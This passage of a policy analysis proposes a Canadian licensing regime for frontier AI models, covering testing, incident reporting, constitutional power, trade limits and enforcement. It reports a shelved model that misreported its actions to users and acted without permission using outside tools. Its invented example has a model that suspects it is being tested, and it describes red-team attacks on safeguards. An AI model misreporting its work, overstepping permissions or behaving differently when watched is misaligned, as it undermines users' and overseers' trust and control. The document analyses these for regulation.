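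The rules for changing a clinical trial would work better. A company must either file an amendment, which gets its own 30-day review, or notify the department, according to Health Canada's *Overview of the Clinical Trial Application Process*. An AI law could require a new review when a model gains a significant ability or loses a safeguard, and only a notice for any other change.

A model may also be on sale abroad before its developer applies in Canada, as happens with medicines. Of 262 new medicines approved abroad between 2019 and 2023, companies had not submitted 74 to Health Canada by December 2025, according to Wladkya (2026), in *Insight into approvals, marketing, and pricing of emerging and innovative medicines 2021-2025*. For drugs approved in both Canada and the United States, American approval came a median of 371 days earlier. To Do Canada reported that the Fraser Institute study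 behind this figure attributes the gap mainly to companies applying late in Canada.

Tegmark expects AI companies to threaten to leave Canada and then stay. Data on new medicines partly support him. Only 20% of the new medicines approved from 2021 to 2024 were on sale in Canada by the end of 2024, but they accounted for 77% of new-medicine sales across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drug companies bring their best sellers to Canada, and AI companies would probably do the same with products like ChatGPT. They might never release a specialised model there if it would have only a few thousand Canadian customers.

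Health Canada can speed up some reviews by relying on the decisions of selected foreign regulators. A Canadian AI regulator couldn't do this yet because none of Canada's allies approves frontier models, but it could use those allies' test results.

Given these differences, not every covered model should need a licence. A developer whose model scores low on the capability screen should only have to notify the regulator. If a model scores higher but stays below every limit, the developer should be able to release it after 30 days unless the regulator objects, with the count paused whenever the developer is slow to answer questions. A licence makes sense for a model that crosses a limit, or for one above the screen whose developer wants to publish the weights, since such a model should never reach the market just because the regulator missed a deadline.

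### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

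The case shows that alignment tests can stop a commercial release, even when the model is more capable than the one on sale. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. If it had released the model, no Canadian official could have objected. Another company with the same results could have released its model.

Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company deserves credit for both decisions, but a law can't depend on voluntary choices like these. When it published its governance framework in May, OpenAI (2026) noted that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. It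 could drop those practices without breaking the law.

Jain's comparison with the previous model suggests a simple test for a regulator, because both models can be run through the same scenarios. If the new model behaves worse, that should be a reason to stop the 30-day clock and ask for an explanation. Making the previous model's result the pass mark would be unfair, because a developer whose last model behaved unusually well would face a higher standard than one whose last model behaved badly.

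Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have delayed customers by only a month or two. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, and it cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. That doesn't prove that OpenAI fixed the earlier model's faults, but it is encouraging after such a short delay.

### Preparing to correct a mistake

Some approvals will be wrong. Before release, a developer should have to show that it can notice a mistake quickly and limit the damage.

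#### Staged access

Giving a model to a few users first is a good way to find common faults, but it can miss rare ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five million Canadians use a service and 1% of them get the new model. If the model seriously harms one user in 10,000 each week, the developer should expect about five cases in the first week. If it harms one in a million, the chance of even one case that week is about 5%.

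A small random group of users will therefore reveal very little about the risk of weapons or major cyberattacks. For those harms, the developer should first release the model to people whose identity and work it has checked. This might not reveal the danger either, but it keeps the model away from most people who would misuse it while outside experts look for problems.

#### Incident reports

Drug companies must notify Health Canada within 24 hours of deciding to recall a product and send a full written report within 72 hours, according to Health Canada's *Drug and natural health products recall guide* (2019). An AI law could use the same deadlines for serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model attacking a real system. It could also require an explanation of the cause within 15 days.

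If a deadline runs from a company's own decision, the company can postpone it by putting off the decision. Health Canada partly deals with this by expecting companies to report a risk as soon as they identify it. For AI, the 24 hours should instead begin when any employee has good reason to think that a serious incident has happened. This would produce some false alarms, and the regulator shouldn't punish a company for withdrawing a report made in good faith.

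#### A responsible officer

The manufacturer's senior executive in Canada and its senior medical or scientific officer must both sign an application to sell a new drug, certifying that the information is accurate and complete. For an AI model, the person who signs should have the authority to stop the release. The signature should cover every test the company ran on the model, including those that went badly.

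A foreign developer may have only a sales office in Toronto, whose manager would know little about the tests. The law should require the head of safety at headquarters to sign a statement that no test results are missing. It should also require the developer to have a representative in Canada whom officials can reach at any hour. The head of safety may still sign under pressure from the chief executive, but people find it harder to leave out a bad result when their own name is on the statement.

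#### A tested way to withdraw the model

Health Canada expects drug companies to have a written recall procedure that names the people in charge and can be carried out outside office hours. In the most serious recalls, the company must confirm that every business it supplied has received the notice. The *Food and Drugs Act* also lets the minister order a correction instead of a return, and a correction is often the better remedy for software.

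Withdrawing a hosted model can be difficult. Cloud providers may also host copies, agents may be partway through jobs, and hospitals and banks may have built systems that fail without the model. The developer should keep the previous model ready to take over, and rehearse the switch before release. An inspector could start the rehearsal at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and measure how long it takes until no copy answers requests from Canada. Four hours would be a reasonable first target.

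Developers of open-weight models can't meet this condition, which is another reason to require a licence before they publish.

### One invented model, from declaration to decision

Heron and the American company that makes it, Alder, are invented. All the dates, results and limits below are illustrative, including the requirement that the safeguards typically take experts at least five hours to break. The example assumes that Canada has adopted the two-stage trigger and the combination of notice, objection and licence.

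| Date in 2029 | Step | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Declaration | 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning | Covered, because the threshold is 10^25 |
| January 12 | Capability screen | High scores in biology and hacking | Full requirements apply |
| February 5 | Behaviour test | Severe harm outside set limits in 2 of 300 runs | Alder holds the release and retrains Heron |
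| March 5 | Behaviour test repeated | No severe harm in 300 new runs | Regulator accepts Alder's explanation of the cause |
| March 12 | Hacking test | No break-ins in 60 runs | Below the limit |
| March 12 | Eight-week biology study | 30 of 400 novices succeed with Heron, 20 of 400 without | Borderline |
| March 16 | Attack on the safeguards | Four teams need 4, 6, 9 and 11 hours; filters block 0.3% of harmless requests | Passes: the median is 7.5 hours, and the false-alarm limit is 0.5% |
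| March 19 | Safety case | Alder's head of safety signs | Review begins |
| April 13 | Outside review | Evaluators repeat 30 results and correct one | Slightly more concern about biology |
| May 4 | Decision | Licence with conditions | Staged release begins May 7 |

The behaviour test found no failures in 300 runs, but in 180 of them Heron wrote that it suspected it was being tested, which weakens the result. The other 120 runs show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate in similar situations is below about 2.5%, compared with 1% for all 300. Retraining also changed Heron during the biology study, so the evaluators had to check that the new version's biology scores matched the old one's.

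Alder mistakenly counted 14 refusals as wrong answers on a set of 200 biology questions. A version of the model without safeguards answered all 14 correctly, which raised the score from 61% to 68%.

In the biology study, the success rate was 7.5% with Heron and 5% without, a ratio of 1.5. Alder could truthfully claim that its best estimate was below the limit of 2, but the 95% upper bound on the ratio is about 2.4. With no prior view of the ratio, there is about a 15% chance that Heron at least doubles a novice's success rate. To rule out a doubling at the same success rates, Alder would need about 1,000 people in each group.

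The rule for capability tests requires the developer to show that a doubling is unlikely, and Alder hasn't. The regulator therefore treats Heron as having crossed the limit, which means it needs a licence. An outside team has already tried and failed to steal a dummy file from Alder's servers, and the safeguards have passed. The regulator grants the licence on four conditions:

- Alder may host Heron but not publish its weights.
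- The biology filters stay on for every account.
- Only 1% of Canadian users get Heron for the first two weeks.
- Alder finishes a larger biology study by September 28.

The regulator could have made Alder finish the larger study before releasing Heron, which would have delayed the release by several more months. With good filters and secure weights, a 15% chance that Heron had crossed the limit probably doesn't justify that delay, though it would if Alder had wanted to publish the weights.

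Under "publish and release", Alder would have put Heron on sale on March 19 with a statement that it was below the limit, and the miscounted refusals might never have been discovered. Under "notify and wait", the regulator would have had the evaluators' report by April 13 and could have published its concerns, but Alder could have released Heron on April 18 without accepting any of the conditions.

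If an objection system had applied to every model, the result would have depended on whether the regulator acted in time. The regulator could have objected by April 18 because the study was too small, and Alder would probably have offered much the same conditions to get the objection lifted. But if the official handling the file had been on leave until April 19, Heron would have gone on sale on April 18 without conditions.

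## Legal power and enforcement against foreign developers

In the Heron example, Alder accepts the regulator's four conditions, although it is an American company that does most of its work outside Canada. A real developer might argue in court that Parliament had no power to pass the law, ask the US government to threaten Canada over it, or ignore it.

### Whether Parliament has the power

Canada's constitution gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights", which covers most contracts and business, so a federal law on releasing AI models would have to fall under one of Parliament's own powers.

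The criminal law power is the safest constitutional basis for a federal law. A law under it needs a prohibition, a penalty, and a purpose such as protecting health or public safety. It can include an elaborate approval system, as the federal rules for medicines do. Parliament could similarly forbid anyone from releasing a covered model without meeting the minimum requirements.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a fairly broad view of this power in its 2020 opinion on the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act, which stops companies from demanding genetic tests or their results as a condition of a contract or service. The federal government itself argued that Parliament had lacked the power to pass the main provisions. The Court upheld them five to four. Three judges in the majority relied on threats to privacy, autonomy and equality as well as health, while the other two relied on health alone. The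 four dissenters thought the provisions really regulated contracts and services, which are provincial matters.

A release law aimed at pathogens and attacks on hospitals would fit both sets of majority reasons, but one aimed at biased answers would depend on the broader reasons, which only three judges supported. Several of the nine judges have since left the Court. The power also has limits. In 1980 the Court rejected federal standards for the composition of "light beer", partly because they had little to do with health. An AI regulator that refused models for giving mediocre answers would have the same problem.

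Parliament can also legislate on matters of national concern. In 2021 the Supreme Court used this power to uphold a federal minimum price on greenhouse gas emissions, by six to three. The subject had to be specific and distinct from provincial matters, the provinces had to be unable to deal with it themselves, and the intrusion on their powers had to be acceptable. Frontier models fit the condition of provincial inability well, because a model released from Calgary is available in Halifax the same day. "Artificial intelligence" as a whole would be far too broad a subject, since it includes classroom software and hospital scheduling. The Court uses this power sparingly because it gives Parliament permanent authority over the subject.

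The general trade and commerce power covers rules for the economy as a whole, such as competition law. In 2011 the Court rejected a national securities law because it regulated the day-to-day business of one industry. In 2018 it accepted a narrower draft law about risks to the entire financial system. A law limited to catastrophic risks from AI looks more like the 2018 draft, but the government would have to explain why regulating frontier developers is different from regulating any other single industry. This power is probably most useful as a backup argument.

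In a 2023 opinion, the Court found most of the federal Impact Assessment Act unconstitutional, partly because federal decisions about a project could depend on effects outside federal authority. A release law should therefore list the harms that can justify refusing a model. If officials could refuse a model because it would eliminate jobs in Ontario, the law would be open to the same objection.

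### Limits under the Charter

A valid federal law must still respect the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The justice minister tabled a Charter Statement for Bill C-34 in the House of Commons on October 19, 2026. The statement explains the tests that a release law would probably face too, although it isn't a legal opinion. The government may limit a right if it can show that the limit is reasonable and justified in a free and democratic society.

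Freedom of expression covers almost any non-violent activity that conveys meaning. Requiring a chatbot to withhold instructions for a pathogen might limit expression, but a court would be very unlikely to strike that requirement down. The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* raises a more realistic concern, that AI companies worried about fines will block lawful but unpopular opinions. A limit on false alarms, like the one in the Heron example, would reduce this risk and give the government a better defence in court.

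A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend, because researchers publish models partly to share what they have learned. The government would have to show that a milder rule wouldn't work. This would be easier if the ban covered only models that exceeded a limit on weapons or hacking capability with their safeguards removed. Foreign companies can win arguments based on free expression. In 2025 an Alberta judge struck down part of the province's privacy rules after Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, argued that they limited its expression.

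The Charter also protects against unreasonable searches. Companies have less privacy in business records than people have in their homes, so a regulator can usually inspect safety records without a warrant, but not once its main purpose is to prove an offence. The law should therefore separate routine inspectors from criminal investigators. Customers' conversations are much more private than test logs, and the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026) objects to Bill C-34 partly because of monitoring and disclosure to the police. A release law can mostly avoid this objection, because the conversations it needs come from testers rather than customers, and developers can remove names from incident reports.

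According to the Charter Statement, a fine can count as punishment if it is out of proportion to what the regulatory purpose requires. The company would then have the rights of someone charged with an offence, including a hearing before an independent tribunal. A court should therefore impose any very large penalty. If the head of safety who signs the developer's statement can go to prison because it is false, the law must at least allow the defence that they took reasonable care to get it right.

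### What the trade agreement forbids

Article 19.16 of the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA) stops each country from requiring access to a foreign company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling its software. An exception, as quoted by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, lets regulators get access "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding".

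Experts disagree about how much room that leaves. Policy Options (2026) calls the exception narrow and finds no general exception for routine oversight. Brookings says the chapter allows for legitimate policy aims such as privacy, consumer protection and national security. A witness told MPs that the article could make some regulation impossible but that nobody had tested it (openparliament.ca).

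Most of the minimum requirements don't need source code, the instructions that programmers write. Evaluators can test a model through an interface and read a safety case without seeing any. Model weights are a less certain case. The *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps". Weights are numbers rather than steps, so they don't fit this definition very well, though a developer's lawyers would surely argue that they do. The training code is clearly source code. Canada should not make handing it over a standing condition of release, but could demand it when investigating a particular model.

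The agreement has other exceptions. Appleton explains in *The Code Canada Has Not Written* that the usual standard of "necessary" is demanding, because a government must show that its goal requires the measure. The exception for essential security is easier to use because each country judges for itself what it needs. That exception would suit rules about bioweapons and attacks on power grids, but would be much less convincing for a rule about lonely teenagers' use of chatbots.

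Article 15.6 generally forbids a country from requiring foreign companies to set up a local office before they sell services across the border. The release requirement that every developer have a representative in Canada could violate this rule. Canada could probably avoid the problem by letting developers name a Canadian law firm to receive legal documents and provide a phone number that someone with authority always answers, wherever that person is.

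The rules must also treat American companies fairly. *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, considers this difficult for any digital policy because so many of the largest companies are American. A threshold based on training compute would cover mostly American models. Applying the same tests to Cohere and to Chinese developers would help show that the law regulates models regardless of the developer's nationality.

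### Pressure outside the agreement

Complying with CUSMA would not protect Canada from retaliation. On July 1, the United States declined to extend the agreement, which started a cycle of annual reviews (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). The agreement stays in force until 2036. In August, Washington imposed 50% tariffs on Canadian goods, including furniture and industrial machinery, under a 1930 law about discrimination against American business. These tariffs have no general exemption for goods that meet CUSMA's rules (Percival, 2026, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*). As of December 2, Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary deal at the G20 summit in mid-December.

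Canada has already given up one digital policy under US trade pressure. It dropped its 3% digital services tax on June 29, 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it and the day before the first payments were due. The talks resumed, but Trump raised tariffs on many Canadian goods about a month later. In *‘Kids just aren’t on the bargaining table’*, Van Dyk (2026) reports that by June 2026 the government was also expected to reverse a decision requiring American streaming services to help pay for Canadian content.

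Culture minister Marc Miller used the phrase in that title when discussing Bill C-34. No minister has made a similar promise about frontier models. So far, American demands have focused on other issues. *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) reports that an industry group representing Amazon, Google and Apple wants the White House to press Canada to scrap its streaming and online news laws and its policies that favour Canadian technology companies.

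The annual reviews could still remove options before Parliament uses them. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, kept by ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible changes, though ICPA had found no full American proposal in published government text. If Canada agreed to treat weights like source code, it might give up the power to inspect them in exchange for lower steel tariffs, and few people outside the negotiations would notice. Ottawa should refuse any such clause unless it clearly allows safety testing before release.

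### Making a foreign company comply

Canadian law can apply to a company with no office in Canada. Bill C-34 would apply to such companies, and courts generally accept jurisdiction over a foreign company with a real and substantial connection to Canada. In December 2024, a British Columbia judge upheld an order against Clearview, which had no office there and had stopped serving Canadian customers.

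Canadian orders and fines can be hard to enforce against a foreign developer. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a seller's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal judge in California then blocked the order's enforcement in the United States. American courts also generally refuse to collect another country's fines. European regulators have fined the American company Clearview AI tens of millions of euros, but there is little sign that it has paid.

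Canada has four main ways to put pressure on a developer.

| Means | Developer with a Canadian business | Developer with no Canadian presence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Strong | Weak, unless Canadian customers owe it money | Nobody can recall a dangerous model by collecting money |
| Blocking orders | Strong, but seldom needed | Fairly good for apps and cloud services | Cuts off harmless users, and others get around it |
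| Government purchasing | Good | Modest | Covers only what governments buy |
| Civil liability | Strong | Possible in the developer's home courts | Works after the harm |

Bill C-34 gives an idea of what fines Parliament might accept. According to DLA Piper, it caps administrative penalties at the greater of $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, and fines for the most serious offences at the greater of $20 million or 5%. For administrative penalties, the $10 million cap applies to any company with worldwide revenue below about $333 million.

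For a large company, the percentage may be higher than it needs to be. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $30 billion and earns 2% of it, or $600 million, in Canada. The maximum administrative penalty would be $900 million, equal to 18 months of its Canadian sales. A company with no Canadian assets would rather stop selling there than pay, so Canada's strongest threat against it is the loss of the Canadian market. Google and Microsoft have more to lose because they have offices, staff and data centres in Canada.

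Blocking a foreign developer's AI works best through the companies that connect customers to it. Canadian courts have ordered internet providers to block a pirate television service, but Apple's and Google's app stores and the large cloud providers are better targets because most customers get AI through them. Italy tried to block the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek told the privacy regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the weights of its models were still free to download.

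Governments can refuse to buy from a developer without proving an offence or finding its assets. Ottawa restricted DeepSeek's app on federal devices in early 2025. If provinces, hospitals and universities adopted the same restrictions, a developer would lose many more customers. But a hacker could still pay for a private account.

American courts are more willing to enforce a Canadian judgment that compensates victims than one that punishes a company, which gives civil liability an advantage over fines. Victims can also sue where the company has its money, as the Tumbler Ridge families and the B.C. government are doing in California. Sookman notes that Bill C-34 creates no general right to sue platforms. Parliament could write a release law that lets people sue if a violation harms them. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a similar right in federal competition law because it was part of a valid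 federal scheme. Aguirre's broader proposal on liability would need the provinces to act, because they make most of the law on compensation.

### Whether companies leave

Tegmark predicted at the House of Commons ethics committee that AI companies would stay in Canada, citing OpenAI, which had threatened to leave the European Union and is still there. But an opinion article in The Epoch Times predicts that Bill C-34 will give AI companies a reason to leave.

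Tegmark's example is accurate, but it doesn't show that a company will accept whatever a government passes. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. The Act was still a draft, and OpenAI had lobbied for changes to it. The final version was easier on general-purpose models than some of the proposals.

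An Italian case is better evidence. In March 2023 the privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy but returned about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check, which were cheap to add.

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 requires the largest platforms to pay for news. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August of that year, but it withdrew only that feature and kept its Canadian users and advertisers. Google threatened to block news too, then agreed to pay $100 million a year. News was worth more to Google's search engine than to Meta, and Meta had reason to fear that other countries would copy the law.

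A company can run a biology study once and send the results to every country that requires it, whereas it has to pay separately in each country that copies a news payment law. This difference favours Tegmark's argument. A company would have more reason to leave if Canada demanded tests that no other country wanted, or took much longer than other countries to decide.

Companies more often delay a release than leave a market. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in February 2025, almost three months after its American launch. Apple's AI features came to European iPhones about five months late, and Apple blamed a competition law. In 2024 Meta withheld models that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation in Europe. These disputes were mostly about privacy and competition, so they are weak evidence of how companies would react to tests for weapons and hacking capabilities.

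Canadians have also waited longer than Europeans for some AI products, even though Canada had no AI law. Google's chatbot Bard arrived in Canada in February 2024, seven months after it reached the EU, though Google was in a dispute with Ottawa over news for part of that time. Anthropic's Claude app arrived in June 2024, about three weeks after its European launch.

Tegmark is probably right about popular products and rules that cost little to follow. He is too confident about specialised models and about his own demand for proof of safety. No company could meet that demand, so it would drive companies out.

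### Acting with allies

A joint rule with the EU would give developers more reason to release models that earn little in Canada. If the extra tests cost $20 million and a specialised model would earn its developer $10 million in profit in Canada, the company would stay out. The EU's economy is roughly nine times as large as Canada's, so if both accepted the same tests, the developer might earn $100 million across the two markets for the same $20 million in testing.

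Verheul wants Canada to work more closely with the EU on digital issues while keeping some independence. Eric Miller, a trade consultant, told the same conference in October that a few markets like Canada and the EU, acting together, can hurt a large American technology company. A joint rule would also make it harder for the US to punish Canada alone, though the US could punish both.

The drawback is that Canada would have to wait for its partners or accept weaker rules. The EU has no approval step before release, and adding one could take years. Canada could start by accepting the report that a developer already prepares for the European AI Office and requiring only what is missing, such as the biology study or a 30-day wait. It could pass these requirements without its partners. Licences for open-weight models depend much more on partners, because a developer refused a licence in Canada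 could publish the same weights from almost anywhere else.

### When a developer refuses

A developer that refuses every request would still leave Canada with some options, depending on how it released the model.

| Requirement | Hosted model, Canadian business | Hosted model, no Canadian presence | Open-weight model, no Canadian presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case, training records and staff interviews | Enforceable with fines | Lost | Lost |
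| Dangerous-capability tests | Enforceable | Only on the public version, with its safeguards on | Canada can run them, but only after publication |
| Alignment tests | Enforceable | Partly, on the public version | Canada can run them, but only after publication |
| Tests of safeguards and crisis responses | Enforceable | Possible through an ordinary account | Of little use, because users can remove the safeguards |
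| Protection of weights from theft | Enforceable as a condition of sale | Lost | Irrelevant once anyone can download them |
| Withdrawal of a dangerous model | Enforceable | App stores and cloud providers can stop offering it | Canadian hosts can remove it, but downloaded copies remain |

Evaluators could test an uncooperative developer's open-weight model more thoroughly than its hosted one, because they could remove the safeguards themselves. They couldn't stop the release, but they could warn hospitals and utilities about what the model can do, and the regulator could keep the model off its list of compliant models.

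For a hosted model, the regulator should treat a refusal to provide evidence as a reason to keep the model off the list, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. Otherwise a developer that hid its test results would be better off than one that disclosed bad results. Canadian businesses would need notice, perhaps 60 days, before they lost a model they already used, unless the regulator had evidence of immediate danger.
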